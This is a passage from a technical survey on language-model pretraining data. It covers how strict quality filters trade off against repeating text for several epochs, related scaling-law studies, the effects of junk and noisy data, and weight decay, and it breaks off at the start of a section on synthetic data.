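A strict filter can make good text run out quickly. Suppose a developer has a pool of 1 trillion tokens and wants to train a model on 1 trillion tokens. A filter that keeps the best 10% leaves 100 billion, so the model has to train on them ten times. A filter that keeps the best half leaves 500 billion, which the model trains on twice. Without a filter, the model trains on everything once, including spam. The best choice depends on how quickly good text loses its value with repetition and on how much worse the rest of the pool is.

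*Loop the Loopies!* (2026), a report on two new language models, describes training for four epochs on about 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text. The models' developers had found earlier that repeating good data can work better than one pass over a larger dataset of lower average quality.

### What is a repeated token worth?

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some of them for hundreds of epochs. They assumed that each pass over the same text is worth a fixed fraction less than the pass before. Adding up the passes and simplifying the sum gives an effective number of training tokens:

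D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repetitions (epochs minus one), and R* is a fitted constant. D′ replaces D in the Chinchilla law. The researchers estimated R* at 15.4 from 182 of their runs. Four epochs mean three repetitions, so D′ = U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4))) = 3.73 × U. The table applies the formula to 100 billion distinct tokens.

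| Epochs | Tokens read | Effective tokens | Value of the last epoch, relative to new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 100% |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 85% |
| 10 | 1,000 billion | 781 billion | 58% |
| 16 | 1,600 billion | 1,058 billion | 39% |
| 40 | 4,000 billion | 1,517 billion | 8% |
| Unlimited | | 1,639 billion | 0% |

Training for four epochs is about as useful as one pass over 3.7 times as many distinct tokens, and training for 40 epochs is about as useful as one pass over 15 times as many. No amount of repetition is more useful than one pass over 16.4 times as many distinct tokens.

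There is strong evidence that repeating data for the first few epochs does little harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion. Benchmark scores also changed little over four epochs, but fell with more repetition. Models with 2.8 billion parameters, each trained on 55 billion tokens including repeats, averaged 20.9 with one epoch, 20.6 with four, 19.2 with 14 and 14.1 with 44.

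The full formula also discounts parameters, since a large model can't use all its parameters if it has little distinct text to learn from. Extra parameters lose their value about three times as fast as extra epochs, so a developer who is short of text should train a smaller model for longer than the Chinchilla law recommends. When Muennighoff and colleagues tested this with 25 billion distinct tokens, a model with 27% fewer parameters than the law recommends reached a lower loss for the same compute.

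The estimate for 40 epochs is much less certain than the one for four. When the researchers fitted the sum of the passes without simplifying it, the formula matched the same runs slightly better but implied that 40 epochs are worth about 33 times the distinct tokens, not 15. For four epochs, the two versions nearly agree, at 3.9 and 3.7. The researchers also left out runs in which too much repetition had made the model worse, because in their formula the value of another epoch can fall to zero but not below it. They note that the formula seriously underestimates the loss of such models, such as those trained for 44 epochs.

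The formula doesn't include quality, but it gives a break-even point if we assume that a token from a larger, worse pool is worth a fixed fraction of a good token on its first reading. Over ten epochs, the average reading of a good token is worth 78% of a first reading (781/1,000), so ten epochs on the good text are better than one epoch on the larger pool if the pool's tokens are worth less than 78% of good ones on average. At 40 epochs, the break-even point falls to 38%.

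### Does better data lose its value more slowly?

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) dropped the assumption that all data lose value at the same rate. They ranked 128 million image-caption pairs by how well each caption fits its image, ignoring any text in the image. They then trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on separate bands of the ranking, each with about 12.8 million pairs.

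For each band, they described the error after n pairs as

error = a × n^b + d

The exponent b is negative, and a more negative value means that the error falls faster. At any point in training, the improvement from one more pair is proportional to b, so b works as a measure of usefulness. The researchers assumed that repetition weakens it:

b after k passes = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

Here τ is the half-life, the number of passes after which b has fallen by half. Each band has its own b and τ.

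The best 10% of pairs started with b = −0.18, and the worst band, from 30% to 40%, started at −0.10. After four epochs, the best pairs had become less useful than unseen pairs from the worst band, which implies a half-life of roughly five epochs. The worse bands had shorter half-lives, probably because they were less diverse.

The researchers then predicted the results of combining bands without training on any combination. They averaged the bands' current exponents and assumed that each half-life grows in proportion to the number of bands. The last column of the table follows from the band sizes.

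| Pairs seen in training | Best filter | Epochs on the selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 million | Top 10% | Up to 8 |
| 100 to 350 million | Top 20% | 4 to 14 |
| 350 to 640 million | Top 30% | 9 to 17 |

Real runs agreed at both ends of this range. Keeping the top 10% of pairs worked best when the model saw 32 million pairs in training, and keeping the top 30% worked best when it saw 640 million. A popular filter that keeps about 10% of pairs raised average accuracy by 7.5 percentage points at 128 million pairs seen. Beyond 450 million, when the model had seen each selected pair about 35 times, training on the unfiltered pool gave better results.

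These numbers may not apply to text. A CLIP model compares each image with many captions, so a pool of n pairs offers about n² comparisons, and language models have nothing equivalent. Goyal and colleagues also say they don't know whether the constants for a band stay the same in a pool 100 times larger. The general result, that the right filter depends on how long the developer will train, is more likely to hold.

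### Repeating filtered web text

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) tested the same tradeoff on language models in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They compared RefinedWeb, a collection of web data, with the roughly one-tenth of it that the *DataComp-LM* classifier had selected. Across a range of compute budgets, ten epochs on the selected data gave better average results on 22 benchmarks than one epoch on RefinedWeb.

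This worked only after a change to weight decay, a training setting that pulls a model's parameters slightly toward zero at every step and makes individual texts harder to memorize. The table shows benchmark scores for models with 12.6 billion parameters, each trained on 252 billion tokens in total from the filtered data.

| Epochs | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
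| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

Doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of what the model lost by training on the text ten times. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay in proportion to the square root of the number of epochs, which would roughly triple it for ten epochs, although doubling worked better in the table. Muennighoff and colleagues had suspected that such settings would reduce the harm from too many parameters, but they didn't adjust weight decay for repetition. Their value of R* may therefore be too low for a well-tuned run.

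Without the higher weight decay, repeating the filtered data could do worse than one pass over RefinedWeb when the distinct tokens fell below the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 per parameter. Training a smaller model on more tokens made repetition safer. Unlike the better image-text bands, the better text datasets didn't lose value more slowly than the worse ones. They started out more valuable and kept their lead. Fang and colleagues expect the lead to disappear if text is much scarcer than compute, in which case training on RefinedWeb a few times would probably be better than training on its best tenth dozens of times.

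Languages with less text than English reach this limit sooner. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) trained models with 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of German web text, using several filters. The scores in the table are averages over six benchmarks.

| Training text | Distinct tokens | Epochs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 100 billion | 1.0 | 34.4 |
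| Coherent pages | 100 billion | 1.0 | 36.5 |
| Informative pages | 65 billion | 1.5 | 38.0 |
| Educational pages | 33 billion | 3.0 | 38.6 |
| Pages that pass all three filters | 28 billion | 3.6 | 39.2 |
| Pages selected by another team's filter | 21 billion | 4.8 | 33.1 |

Training repeatedly on strictly filtered text was better than training once on random text, by almost five points, and the advantage lasted to at least seven epochs. Part of the advantage may come from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The researchers trained a separate tokenizer for each dataset, and the one for the most strictly filtered dataset needed fewer tokens per word, so the model trained on that dataset got about 13% more words for the same number of tokens.

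The last row shows that a strict filter isn't enough. That dataset did worse than random text after 4.8 epochs, and Aynetdinov and colleagues blame the weaker models that the other team used to rate pages. Its documents were also less than half as long as those in the random sample, which alone could have hurt its results. Repeating text also repeats the filter's mistakes, so an inaccurate quality score does more harm in a long training run.

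One recent experiment favors keeping worse text. *Introspective X Training* (2026) trained models on documents labeled by quality for one to eight epochs. Models trained only on the top tier got worse on both benchmarks beyond about 10^21 FLOPs, and adding lower tiers helped more as compute grew. The labels may explain part of this, since they let a model learn from bad pages without imitating them.

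### Repeating documents instead of datasets

Developers can repeat some documents more often than others. Fang and colleagues noticed that the filtered data from *DataComp-LM* already contain many near-duplicates, because its developers had removed duplicates only within separate parts of the collection. In a large version, 83% of the documents were near-duplicates. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens chosen from this data in different ways.

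| How they chose the tokens | Average of 22 benchmarks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep groups of copies together | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Remove all duplicates, then sample at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sample at random | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Keep one copy of documents with at least seven | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| Keep one copy of the best documents | 46.1 | 46.0 |

Keeping many copies gave the worst result, as the leave-one-out example suggests. But sampling at random worked better than removing all duplicates first, because a random sample is more likely to include documents with many copies, which tend to be better. Keeping only documents with at least seven copies still gave good results, even though it discarded more than 96% of all documents. The number of copies on the web is a sign of quality, and ordinary deduplication removes this information. For the last row, the researchers ranked each document by the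 worse of its two ranks, one from the *DataComp-LM* classifier and one from the number of copies.

In that experiment, the developer could choose from 3.8 trillion tokens, so good documents were plentiful and repeating them was unnecessary. The researchers then limited themselves to 280 billion tokens, many of them duplicates. The best method gave each document between zero and five copies, in proportion to its score. It averaged 41.2, against 40.4 for repeating a wider range of documents about three times each. The difference is small and may be partly noise, but it makes sense to repeat excellent documents more times than mediocre ones.

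### How strict should the filter be?

Larger models can benefit from a looser filter even when good data isn't scarce. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) ranked web documents by their similarity to examples from ten benchmarks, then fitted scaling laws to over 500 models trained on different selections. The best filter kept the top 3% of the text at 10^20 FLOPs and the top 30% at 10^23. The 30% figure is an extrapolation, because the runs used for the fits stopped at 6 × 10^21.

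The researchers say that the trend appears before models start to repeat text, and the arithmetic supports this. At the Chinchilla ratio, 10^23 FLOPs is enough to train a 29-billion-parameter model on 580 billion tokens. Even the top 3% of the main 24-trillion-token pool contained 720 billion tokens. Larger models seem to benefit from a wider range of text even when a narrower selection has enough text to avoid repetition.

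Hidden repetition could still contribute to the trend. The main pool contained many near-duplicates, and a strict filter may concentrate them, as the *DataComp-LM* filter did. The trend also appeared in Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, whose developers removed near-duplicates from the whole collection. But Nemotron-CC includes up to five rewritten versions of each of its best pages, which repeat the same facts in different words.

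The best strictness also depends on what the developer measures. On Nemotron-CC, selecting data this way cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 10.4 on ARC Easy but only 1.8 on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning about pronouns. When the researchers selected data from the main pool the same way, the model scored 44.2 on 39 other benchmarks, below the 46.3 of a model trained on the general-purpose selection from *DataComp-LM*. A filter that suits ten benchmarks may therefore be too narrow for others. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that with enough compute, training on unfiltered data works best.

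### Mixing scarce text with fresh text

Developers can also repeat only a scarce source and keep the rest of the training text new, rather than repeat or replace a whole dataset. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, an Apple study by Sedova, Seto and colleagues, examined this in more than 2,000 runs with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. The scarce sources included German, French and Swahili text, mathematics, Wikipedia, scientific papers and high-scoring web pages.

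A model reads the scarce source r = h × D/U times, where h is the source's share of the training text, D is the number of training tokens, and U is the number of tokens in the source. For example, a model trained on 10.1 billion tokens, with 9.5% of them drawn from a set of 50 million German tokens, reads that set about 19 times. This share was close to the best for the smallest model. Across the settings, the number of readings that gave the lowest loss on the scarce kind of text rose with the training budget and reached 15 to 20. Larger models needed fewer readings before they began to overfit and their loss on unseen German text started to rise, but they reached a lower loss first.

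The researchers applied the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues to the scarce source only:

D_eff = (1 − h) × D + v × U × [1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))]

The first term counts the fresh tokens in full. The second counts the effective tokens of the scarce source, and the fitted constant v is the value of one such token relative to a fresh one. The loss is E + A/D_eff^α + γ × h, where the last term is a penalty that rises with the share of scarce text. The constant r₁ corresponds to R*.

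They fitted this law to the first half of training and tested it on the second. It explained 95% of the variation in loss for German and 71% for quality-filtered web text, on a measure that gives more weight to runs with heavy repetition. A version that treated repeated tokens as new explained only 78% and 14%. The law was less reliable for choosing the mixture. The share it recommended was typically off by a factor of 1.2 for German and 3 for filtered text. Sedova and colleagues suggest that bands of quality affect the model in ways that effective tokens don't fully describe.

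The study also tested whether a developer should loosen the filter instead of repeating the best text. The researchers divided web pages into bands by their *DataComp-LM* classifier score, then trained models of about 100 million parameters on each band mixed with ordinary web text. In the test with the smallest pools, the top 1% contained only 26 million tokens. After 30 billion training tokens, the model trained with the band from the 90th to the 99th percentile had a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the model trained with the top 1%.

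This is a large difference, but the test put the top 1% at a disadvantage. The smallest share tested was 10%, which means training on the same 26 million tokens about 115 times in a run of 30 billion. For 20 passes, the share would have to be about 1.7%. The result shows that training on a tiny set 115 times is a bad idea, but it leaves open whether a small share of the best text would have beaten a larger share of good text.

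The larger the pool, the longer the broader band took to overtake the narrower one. With the smallest pools, the band from the 90th to the 99th percentile overtook the one from the 95th to the 99th after about 5 billion training tokens. With pools five times as large, it did so after about 14 billion, and with pools ten times as large, it hadn't done so by 30 billion. When the researchers cut all the sets to the same size, so that models read each set equally often, stricter filters gave a lower loss throughout. However, they measured loss on the text used to train the classifier, and earlier results show that a lower loss on such reference sets doesn't always come with better benchmark scores.

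### Why the limits on repetition differ

The limits on repetition reported in these studies seem very different, mostly because the studies differed in what was repeated, what it was mixed with and what was tested.

| Study | Repeated data | Fresh data mixed in | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Whole sample of C4 | None | Loss on C4 | 4 epochs almost as good as new text, little gain after about 16 |
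| Goyal and colleagues | Best 10% of image-caption pairs | None | Image recognition | Better than a looser filter up to about 8 epochs |
| Fang and colleagues | Best 10% of filtered web text | None | 22 benchmarks | 10 epochs better than one on the larger pool, with more weight decay |
| Aynetdinov and colleagues | Best 5% of German web pages | None | Six benchmarks | At least 7 epochs better than one on random text |
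| Sedova and colleagues | Small sets of scarce text | Most of the training text | Loss on the scarce kind of text | Best result at 15 to 20 readings |

The well-known limit of four epochs comes from comparing repeated text with new text of the same quality. A developer who has run out of good text must choose between repeating it and adding worse text. The worse the new text is, the longer repetition stays worthwhile. Ten epochs can therefore be a good choice, even though the tenth is worth much less than the first.

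Mixing scarce data with fresh text also raises the limit on repetition. The fresh text makes up most of each training batch and keeps teaching the model about language in general, so the model overfits the scarce data later. Repeating the scarce data too many times still does harm. Muennighoff and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Hernandez and colleagues in which repeating just 0.1% of the training data 100 times made a model significantly worse.

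How many times data can usefully be repeated also depends on model size. In the Apple experiments, larger models overfit after fewer passes over the data. In the Wikipedia-based comparison described earlier, the best number of passes was lower at 80 million parameters than at 35 million. InfoLaw likewise assumes that larger models gain less from later passes. Repetition limits measured on small models may therefore be too high for large ones.

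Repetition makes quality harder to put in a scaling law, because a good token's value falls each time it is repeated. The rate of decline depends on the model's size, its weight decay and the other text in the mixture. A filter's value therefore depends on the size of the pool and the length of the run, so a developer can't assign one fixed number to "the top 10%".

### What nobody has measured

The published experiments leave out several combinations of model size, pool size and strictness that developers of large models need to know about:

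- **Large models on repeated, filtered text.** The largest run in the table from Fang and colleagues used about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOPs, a thirtieth of the compute for Chinchilla in 2022. No comparison covers models with hundreds of billions of parameters, or several epochs over trillions of filtered tokens.
- **Strictness and repetition together.** Fang and colleagues repeated a dataset of one fixed strictness, and Mizrahi and colleagues varied strictness without repetition. The InfoLaw runs varied both, but with at most 7 billion parameters and without comparing pools of different quality.
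- **Pool size with larger models.** The tests in which the broad filter lost its advantage used only models with about 100 million parameters. Larger models overfit sooner, which favors a broader filter, but they also need more text, so the crossover could move either way.
- **Very strict filters in small doses.** No run mixed the top 1% of web text into fresh text at a share below 10%, where the best number of readings probably lies for small pools.
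- **Scarce text in mixtures above 1 billion parameters.** The limit of 15 to 20 readings comes from models with at most 805 million parameters, and the researchers say they don't know whether their fitted exponents hold for models with several billion.

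## Does filtering stop helping when compute is large?

If the best filter gets looser as compute grows, the best choice at some budget may be no filter. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto argued this in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (May 2026). The title refers to a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods with more compute eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. A quality filter relies on such knowledge because someone has to decide what good text looks like.

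### The best loss a dataset can give

Developers usually compare datasets at a fixed compute budget. Mohri and colleagues asked how good a model could get from each dataset if compute were unlimited. For a dataset S, the answer is the lowest loss over every model size N and every number of training steps T:

L*(S) = min L(N, T, S)

They approximated this with models of five sizes, from 15 million to 7 billion parameters, and many training lengths.

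With a fixed compute budget, filtering helps because every bad page a model trains on takes the place of a better one. With unlimited compute, the model can train on the bad pages and still repeat the good ones as often as is useful, so removing the bad pages helps only if training on them does harm.

The researchers compared the smallest pool, a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, with five filtered versions of it. RefinedWeb's rules left fewer than 100 million tokens, and the *DataComp-LM* filter left about 13 million, or 2% of the pool. Unfiltered text gave a lower loss than the filtered versions once the models were large enough and trained for long enough. After only about one pass over the unfiltered pool, a model with 1 billion parameters had a lower loss than the same model's best on the RefinedWeb version.

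The filtered versions were extremely small for models of this size, so they may have done worse because they contained too little text. To check, the researchers gave the *DataComp-LM* version 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had. The full pool and the looser filters still did better when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. Results on three easy benchmarks (PIQA, ARC Easy and SocialIQA, which asks about social situations) showed roughly the same trends but were much noisier.

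### Adding random strings and shuffled pages

The researchers also made the pool worse on purpose, by adding random strings in one test and documents with shuffled words in another. The additions did little harm to large models that trained for long enough, and the shuffled documents even helped. A model with 330 million parameters predicted ordinary Common Crawl pages better after training on the pool plus twice as much shuffled text than after training on the pool alone.

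Shuffled pages may help because they still show which words tend to occur together. They may also help simply by making it harder for the model to memorize the real pages. The advantage disappeared for the first token of a document. At that point the model has no evidence of whether the document is shuffled, so its prediction has to cover both possibilities.

Subramanyam and colleagues found that noise raised the loss, but they damaged documents that the model would otherwise have trained on intact. Mohri and colleagues kept the real text unchanged and added to it. A damaged page that is worth almost nothing can raise the loss when it replaces an intact page and still do no harm when it is added alongside intact pages.

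Noise can also make a training run fail. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) tested this by inserting random tokens drawn from a set of only five, the most disruptive kind of noise found in the study. Larger models diverged more often than smaller ones. When a model diverges, its training becomes unstable and the loss stops improving normally. The number of layers (successive stages of computation) mattered most. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs at a noise ratio of only 5%. Real web pages rarely contain noise like this, but the result shows that a larger model isn't automatically more tolerant of noise.

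### Why a larger model may keep junk apart

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can process bad text with components that don't interact with the ones it uses for good text. They prove a version of this for a very simple model, which multiplies its input by a matrix to get its output. The rank of the matrix, r, is the number of independent patterns it can hold, so it plays the part of model size. The training examples come from several tasks, each with one pattern to learn. The inputs of different tasks don't overlap, so the input alone shows which task an example belongs to. The lowest error the model can reach is

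σ²(r+1) + σ²(r+2) + … + noise

The σ's are the strengths of the patterns in the training data, ordered from strongest to weakest. A task that supplies more of the examples has a stronger pattern. The model learns the r strongest patterns and misses the rest.

Suppose seven-eighths of the examples are junk and one-eighth are useful, and the two tasks are otherwise equally strong and have unrelated outputs. The values of σ² are then 0.875 and 0.125. A model of rank 1 learns only the junk, while a model of rank 2 learns both patterns and the junk does no harm.

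The proof assumes unlimited examples, so it can't show how much extra training the junk requires. It also assumes the inputs are separable, which isn't true of some kinds of bad text.

### Text that states falsehoods

A sentence that names Copenhagen as the capital of France starts exactly like one that names Paris. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model of any size would learn the wrong capital if it were trained on enough sentences that name Copenhagen.

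They describe this case with a second simple model, in which the training examples most similar to a question vote on the answer. Let p be the share of the votes that are right. If a filter keeps a fraction t of the right votes and a fraction f of the wrong ones, it lowers the loss by

−ln(p + (1 − p) × f/t)

| Right votes before filtering | Right votes kept | Wrong votes kept | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
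| 50% | 50% | 10% | −0.51 |
| 90% | 50% | 10% | −0.08 |
| 90% | 1% | 2% | +0.10 |

A filter helps only if it keeps a larger share of the right votes than of the wrong ones, and it can't help much if most votes were right already. The last row shows how a very strict filter can do harm by removing nearly all the pages that answer a question.

To see how common falsehoods are, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages that shared keywords with questions from four MMLU subjects, and used a language model to classify each page. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1 in every subject. But these are textbook subjects with rare keywords, and the ratio could be much worse for health advice or popular misconceptions. The researchers call the check very brief and accept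 that models may learn some errors from the full crawl.

### When would the whole crawl win?

Larger pools changed the result considerably. The table shows when the unfiltered pool overtook its RefinedWeb version for a 1-billion-parameter model. The last two columns follow from the number of passes.

| Pool | Passes needed | Tokens read | Compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | about 1 | 0.7 billion | 4 × 10^18 |
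| 2 billion tokens | about 3 | 6 billion | 4 × 10^19 |
| 10 billion tokens | about 10 | 100 billion | 6 × 10^20 |

When the pool was 15 times as large, it took about 150 times as much compute for the unfiltered version to outperform the filtered one. Larger models reached that point in fewer passes over the data, while a model with 80 million parameters never reached it on the largest pool.

Mohri and colleagues then estimated when the whole *DataComp-LM* pool, with 240 trillion tokens, would overtake its RefinedWeb version. They had to assume how model size and training length grow together, so they tried two rules. One fixes training tokens at 600 per parameter, a ratio taken from DeepSeek V4. The other fixes epochs at four. For each rule and model size, they estimated the pool size at which the crossover would satisfy the rule. They then fitted a power law to these estimates and extended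 it to 240 trillion tokens.

Both rules put the crossover near 10^30 FLOPs. The researchers cite an estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOPs for the largest training runs, so the crossover is at about 2,000 times that compute. It is also at ten times a forecast they cite for 2030.

The two rules give the same compute but very different training runs. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10^30 FLOPs would train a model with 17 trillion parameters for about 42 epochs. At four epochs, the same compute would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

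The power laws have an R² above 0.99, but each is fitted to at most five points, one per model size. Some crossovers were extrapolated from runs that ended too early. Under the first rule, the 1-billion-parameter model reads about 600 billion tokens, but it needed only about 100 billion for the largest pool, so the matching pool must be larger than any tested. The forecast uses a pool 24,000 times larger, and more than a billion times more compute, than the last row of the table.

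Another trend gives a similar estimate of when filtering stops helping, though the agreement may be a coincidence. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the best percentage of one data pool to keep was 0.006 × C^0.14, where C is compute in FLOPs. This reaches 100%, meaning no filtering, near 10^30 FLOPs. For a second pool, the exponent was 0.25, and the same calculation gives about 10^25 FLOPs, which developers have already exceeded.

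The full crawl also has a larger share of duplicates than the small pools, because copies of the same page rarely end up together in a small sample. Its 240 trillion tokens therefore contain less unique text than we would estimate from the small pools, and unique text is the main advantage of leaving a crawl unfiltered. Mohri and colleagues don't expect duplicates to change the general conclusion, because their models repeat text anyway.

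The study also leaves out much of how developers now train models:

- **Post-training**, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, might reduce or enlarge the differences between datasets. Aynetdinov and colleagues found that filtered German text kept its advantage after fine-tuning. The model trained on random pages then answered 9.1% of questions correctly, and the one trained on coherent pages 12.4%. These were small models on a small budget, so the result says little about 10^30 FLOPs.
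- **Mixture-of-experts models** contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. Mohri and colleagues note that such models may be less stable and need more careful data selection.
- **Synthetic data** would add to the supply of good text. If bad pages help because they contain information, this would only delay the crossover. If they help mainly by making memorization harder, synthetic data might be better at every budget.

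### Junk facts and memory

There is also direct evidence that junk can do serious harm. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store. They invented people, gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city, and trained models on short biographies. They drew nearly all these details at random from known lists, so they could calculate how many bits a model had stored. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

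They then made seven-eighths of the training text junk. The junk was biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. The table compares the results with those from a run that had 100 exposures to each useful fact and no junk.

| Exposures to each useful fact | Total training | Useful facts stored |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 times as long | as little as 1/20 |
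| 300 | 24 times as long | 1/3 |
| 600 | 48 times as long | 2/3 |
| 1,000 | 80 times as long | about 3/4 |

More training reduced the harm, as Mohri and colleagues would predict, but 80 times as much training didn't remove it.

Two variations suggest why. When the junk described only 1,000 people over and over, it did no harm. When the researchers put a special marker, with no explanation, at the start of every useful biography, the loss of storage at 100 exposures fell from twentyfold to twofold, and at 300 exposures it disappeared. Without the marker, the junk biographies look exactly like the useful ones, so the model can't treat them differently. This is close to the condition in the matrix argument, where junk is harmless only if the input identifies it as junk. A page of advertising is much easier to recognize as junk than a biography of the wrong person.

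The models also differed in spare capacity. The junk biographies contained roughly 5 billion bits, enough to fill a model with 2.5 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter. Mohri and colleagues used models far larger than the Chinchilla ratio gives for their data. For a pool of 670 million tokens, that ratio gives about 34 million parameters, and their largest model was about 200 times that size.

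Quality labels may let a developer keep weaker text with less harm to the model. *Introspective X Training* put a quality label in front of mathematics and code documents and trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 106 billion tokens. The model averaged 48.7 on benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for a model trained on the same text without labels.

### Getting more out of a small dataset

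The lowest loss you can reach with a dataset also depends on the training method. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, fixed the data at 200 million tokens of web text and looked for the lowest loss with unlimited compute. With the usual method, adding epochs or parameters eventually made the models overfit. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

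Much stronger weight decay fixed this. The best values were as high as 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1, and with them the loss kept falling as models grew. The loss followed the formula 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions of parameters, so 3.43 is the estimated limit for an infinitely large model. Using an ensemble, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions, lowered the loss further.

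| Method | Best loss | Data the usual method would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weight decay | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Tuned weight decay | 3.43 (limit) | 2.29 times as much |
| Tuned weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 (limit) | 5.17 times as much |

The limits are extrapolations, but an actual ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters improved results as much as 3.75 times the data would. The gains were similar for datasets of up to 1.6 billion tokens. The final model doesn't have to be large either. Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

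These results raise a doubt about the comparison by Mohri and colleagues. Filtered datasets are smaller, so they suffer most from overfitting, and the study tuned weight decay only between 0.1 and 0.5. These values are closer to those of Kim and colleagues than they look, because weight decay acts in proportion to the learning rate and Mohri and colleagues mostly used higher rates. The product of weight decay and learning rate is at most 0.0025 for their 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.0032 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model of Kim and colleagues. But it is at most 0.0005 for the 7-billion-parameter model of Mohri and colleagues, so the filtered datasets might have done better at that size with stronger weight decay.

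Better training methods would also improve models trained on the unfiltered pool. Kim and colleagues predict that their methods have the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by a roughly constant factor at every scale. If that factor were the same for both datasets, the unfiltered pool would probably still produce the better model with enough compute, but nobody has measured whether the crossover would come earlier or later.

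### Evidence since May 2026

The closest independent test is *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (September 2026). The researchers mixed filtered and unfiltered text from *DataComp-LM* in five proportions, from all filtered to all unfiltered, and varied how many times they repeated it in training. A larger share of unfiltered text consistently gave worse results. But training on unfiltered text without repetition was better than repeating strictly filtered text, and the researchers think a moderate filter with some repetition would probably beat both.

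This agrees with Mohri and colleagues that unfiltered text can be better than a small filtered set that the model has to repeat. The study's main finding, that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data than ordinary ones, is also relevant to a gap in their work. A strict filter forces more repetition, so the crossover might come sooner for these models. But ordinary models trained on at least 50% unfiltered text seemed to deteriorate faster with repetition, which casts doubt on a forecast that may require 42 epochs. Nobody appears to have repeated the original comparison on pools larger than 10 billion tokens.

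Filtering still helps at ordinary amounts of compute. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained models of several sizes on 172 billion tokens from three web datasets, and filtered text gave significantly better results than randomly chosen text on eight common tasks. Mohri and colleagues accept this and expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck.

A better filter could also postpone the crossover. In *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, Liang (2026) used a language model to turn the raw code of each web page into clean text or discard the page, following a written description of useful training text. This produced 13.5 times as many tokens as the *DataComp-LM* method did from the same crawl. Models with 157 million to 2.9 billion parameters also reached a lower loss when trained on these tokens than on two existing datasets, by up to 12.9%.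 The forecast of 10^30 FLOPs assumes RefinedWeb's older rules. A method that keeps more of the useful text and cleans it up leaves the unfiltered crawl with a smaller advantage.

### What makes a document bad?

When compute is limited, a document is bad if training on it improves the model less than training on the text it displaces. An advertisement is bad in this sense as long as the developer has better pages that the model hasn't been trained on. Once the model has been trained on those pages dozens of times, the same advertisement may improve it more than another repetition would.

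A document could also be bad in a stronger sense, if it made even a very large and fully trained model worse. Experiments by Mohri and colleagues suggest that little web text is bad in this way, apart from falsehoods that the model can't tell from the truth. But these experiments used small pools of data and mostly measured loss, and Allen-Zhu and Li show that a model may need far more training to overcome the effect of junk.

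A fixed quality score can't capture this difference. A scaling law that discounts repeated tokens can capture part of it, but would still need to include model size. In the largest pool, adding the rejected pages helped the model with 1 billion parameters but never the one with 80 million.

When developers build a dataset, they can keep the rejected pages with their scores and wait to decide how often to use them until they know the size of the training run. Marin's pipeline, as Held describes it, already works partly this way, with separate sampling rates for its quality bands.

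## Do the findings hold for synthetic data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

Most of the experiments so far trained a new model on human-written text. Developers also use text generated by other models, and they keep training a model after the initial stage. They can generate unlimited synthetic text, but it may contain little that is new. Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned a lot, so an example helps only with what the model hasn't yet learned. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training text by attempting tasks, and the developer supplies the tasks and a way to grade the attempts.

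### How much of the training text should be synthetic?

Developers often make synthetic text by having a language model rewrite web pages, for example as questions and answers. They then add the new versions to the training set.

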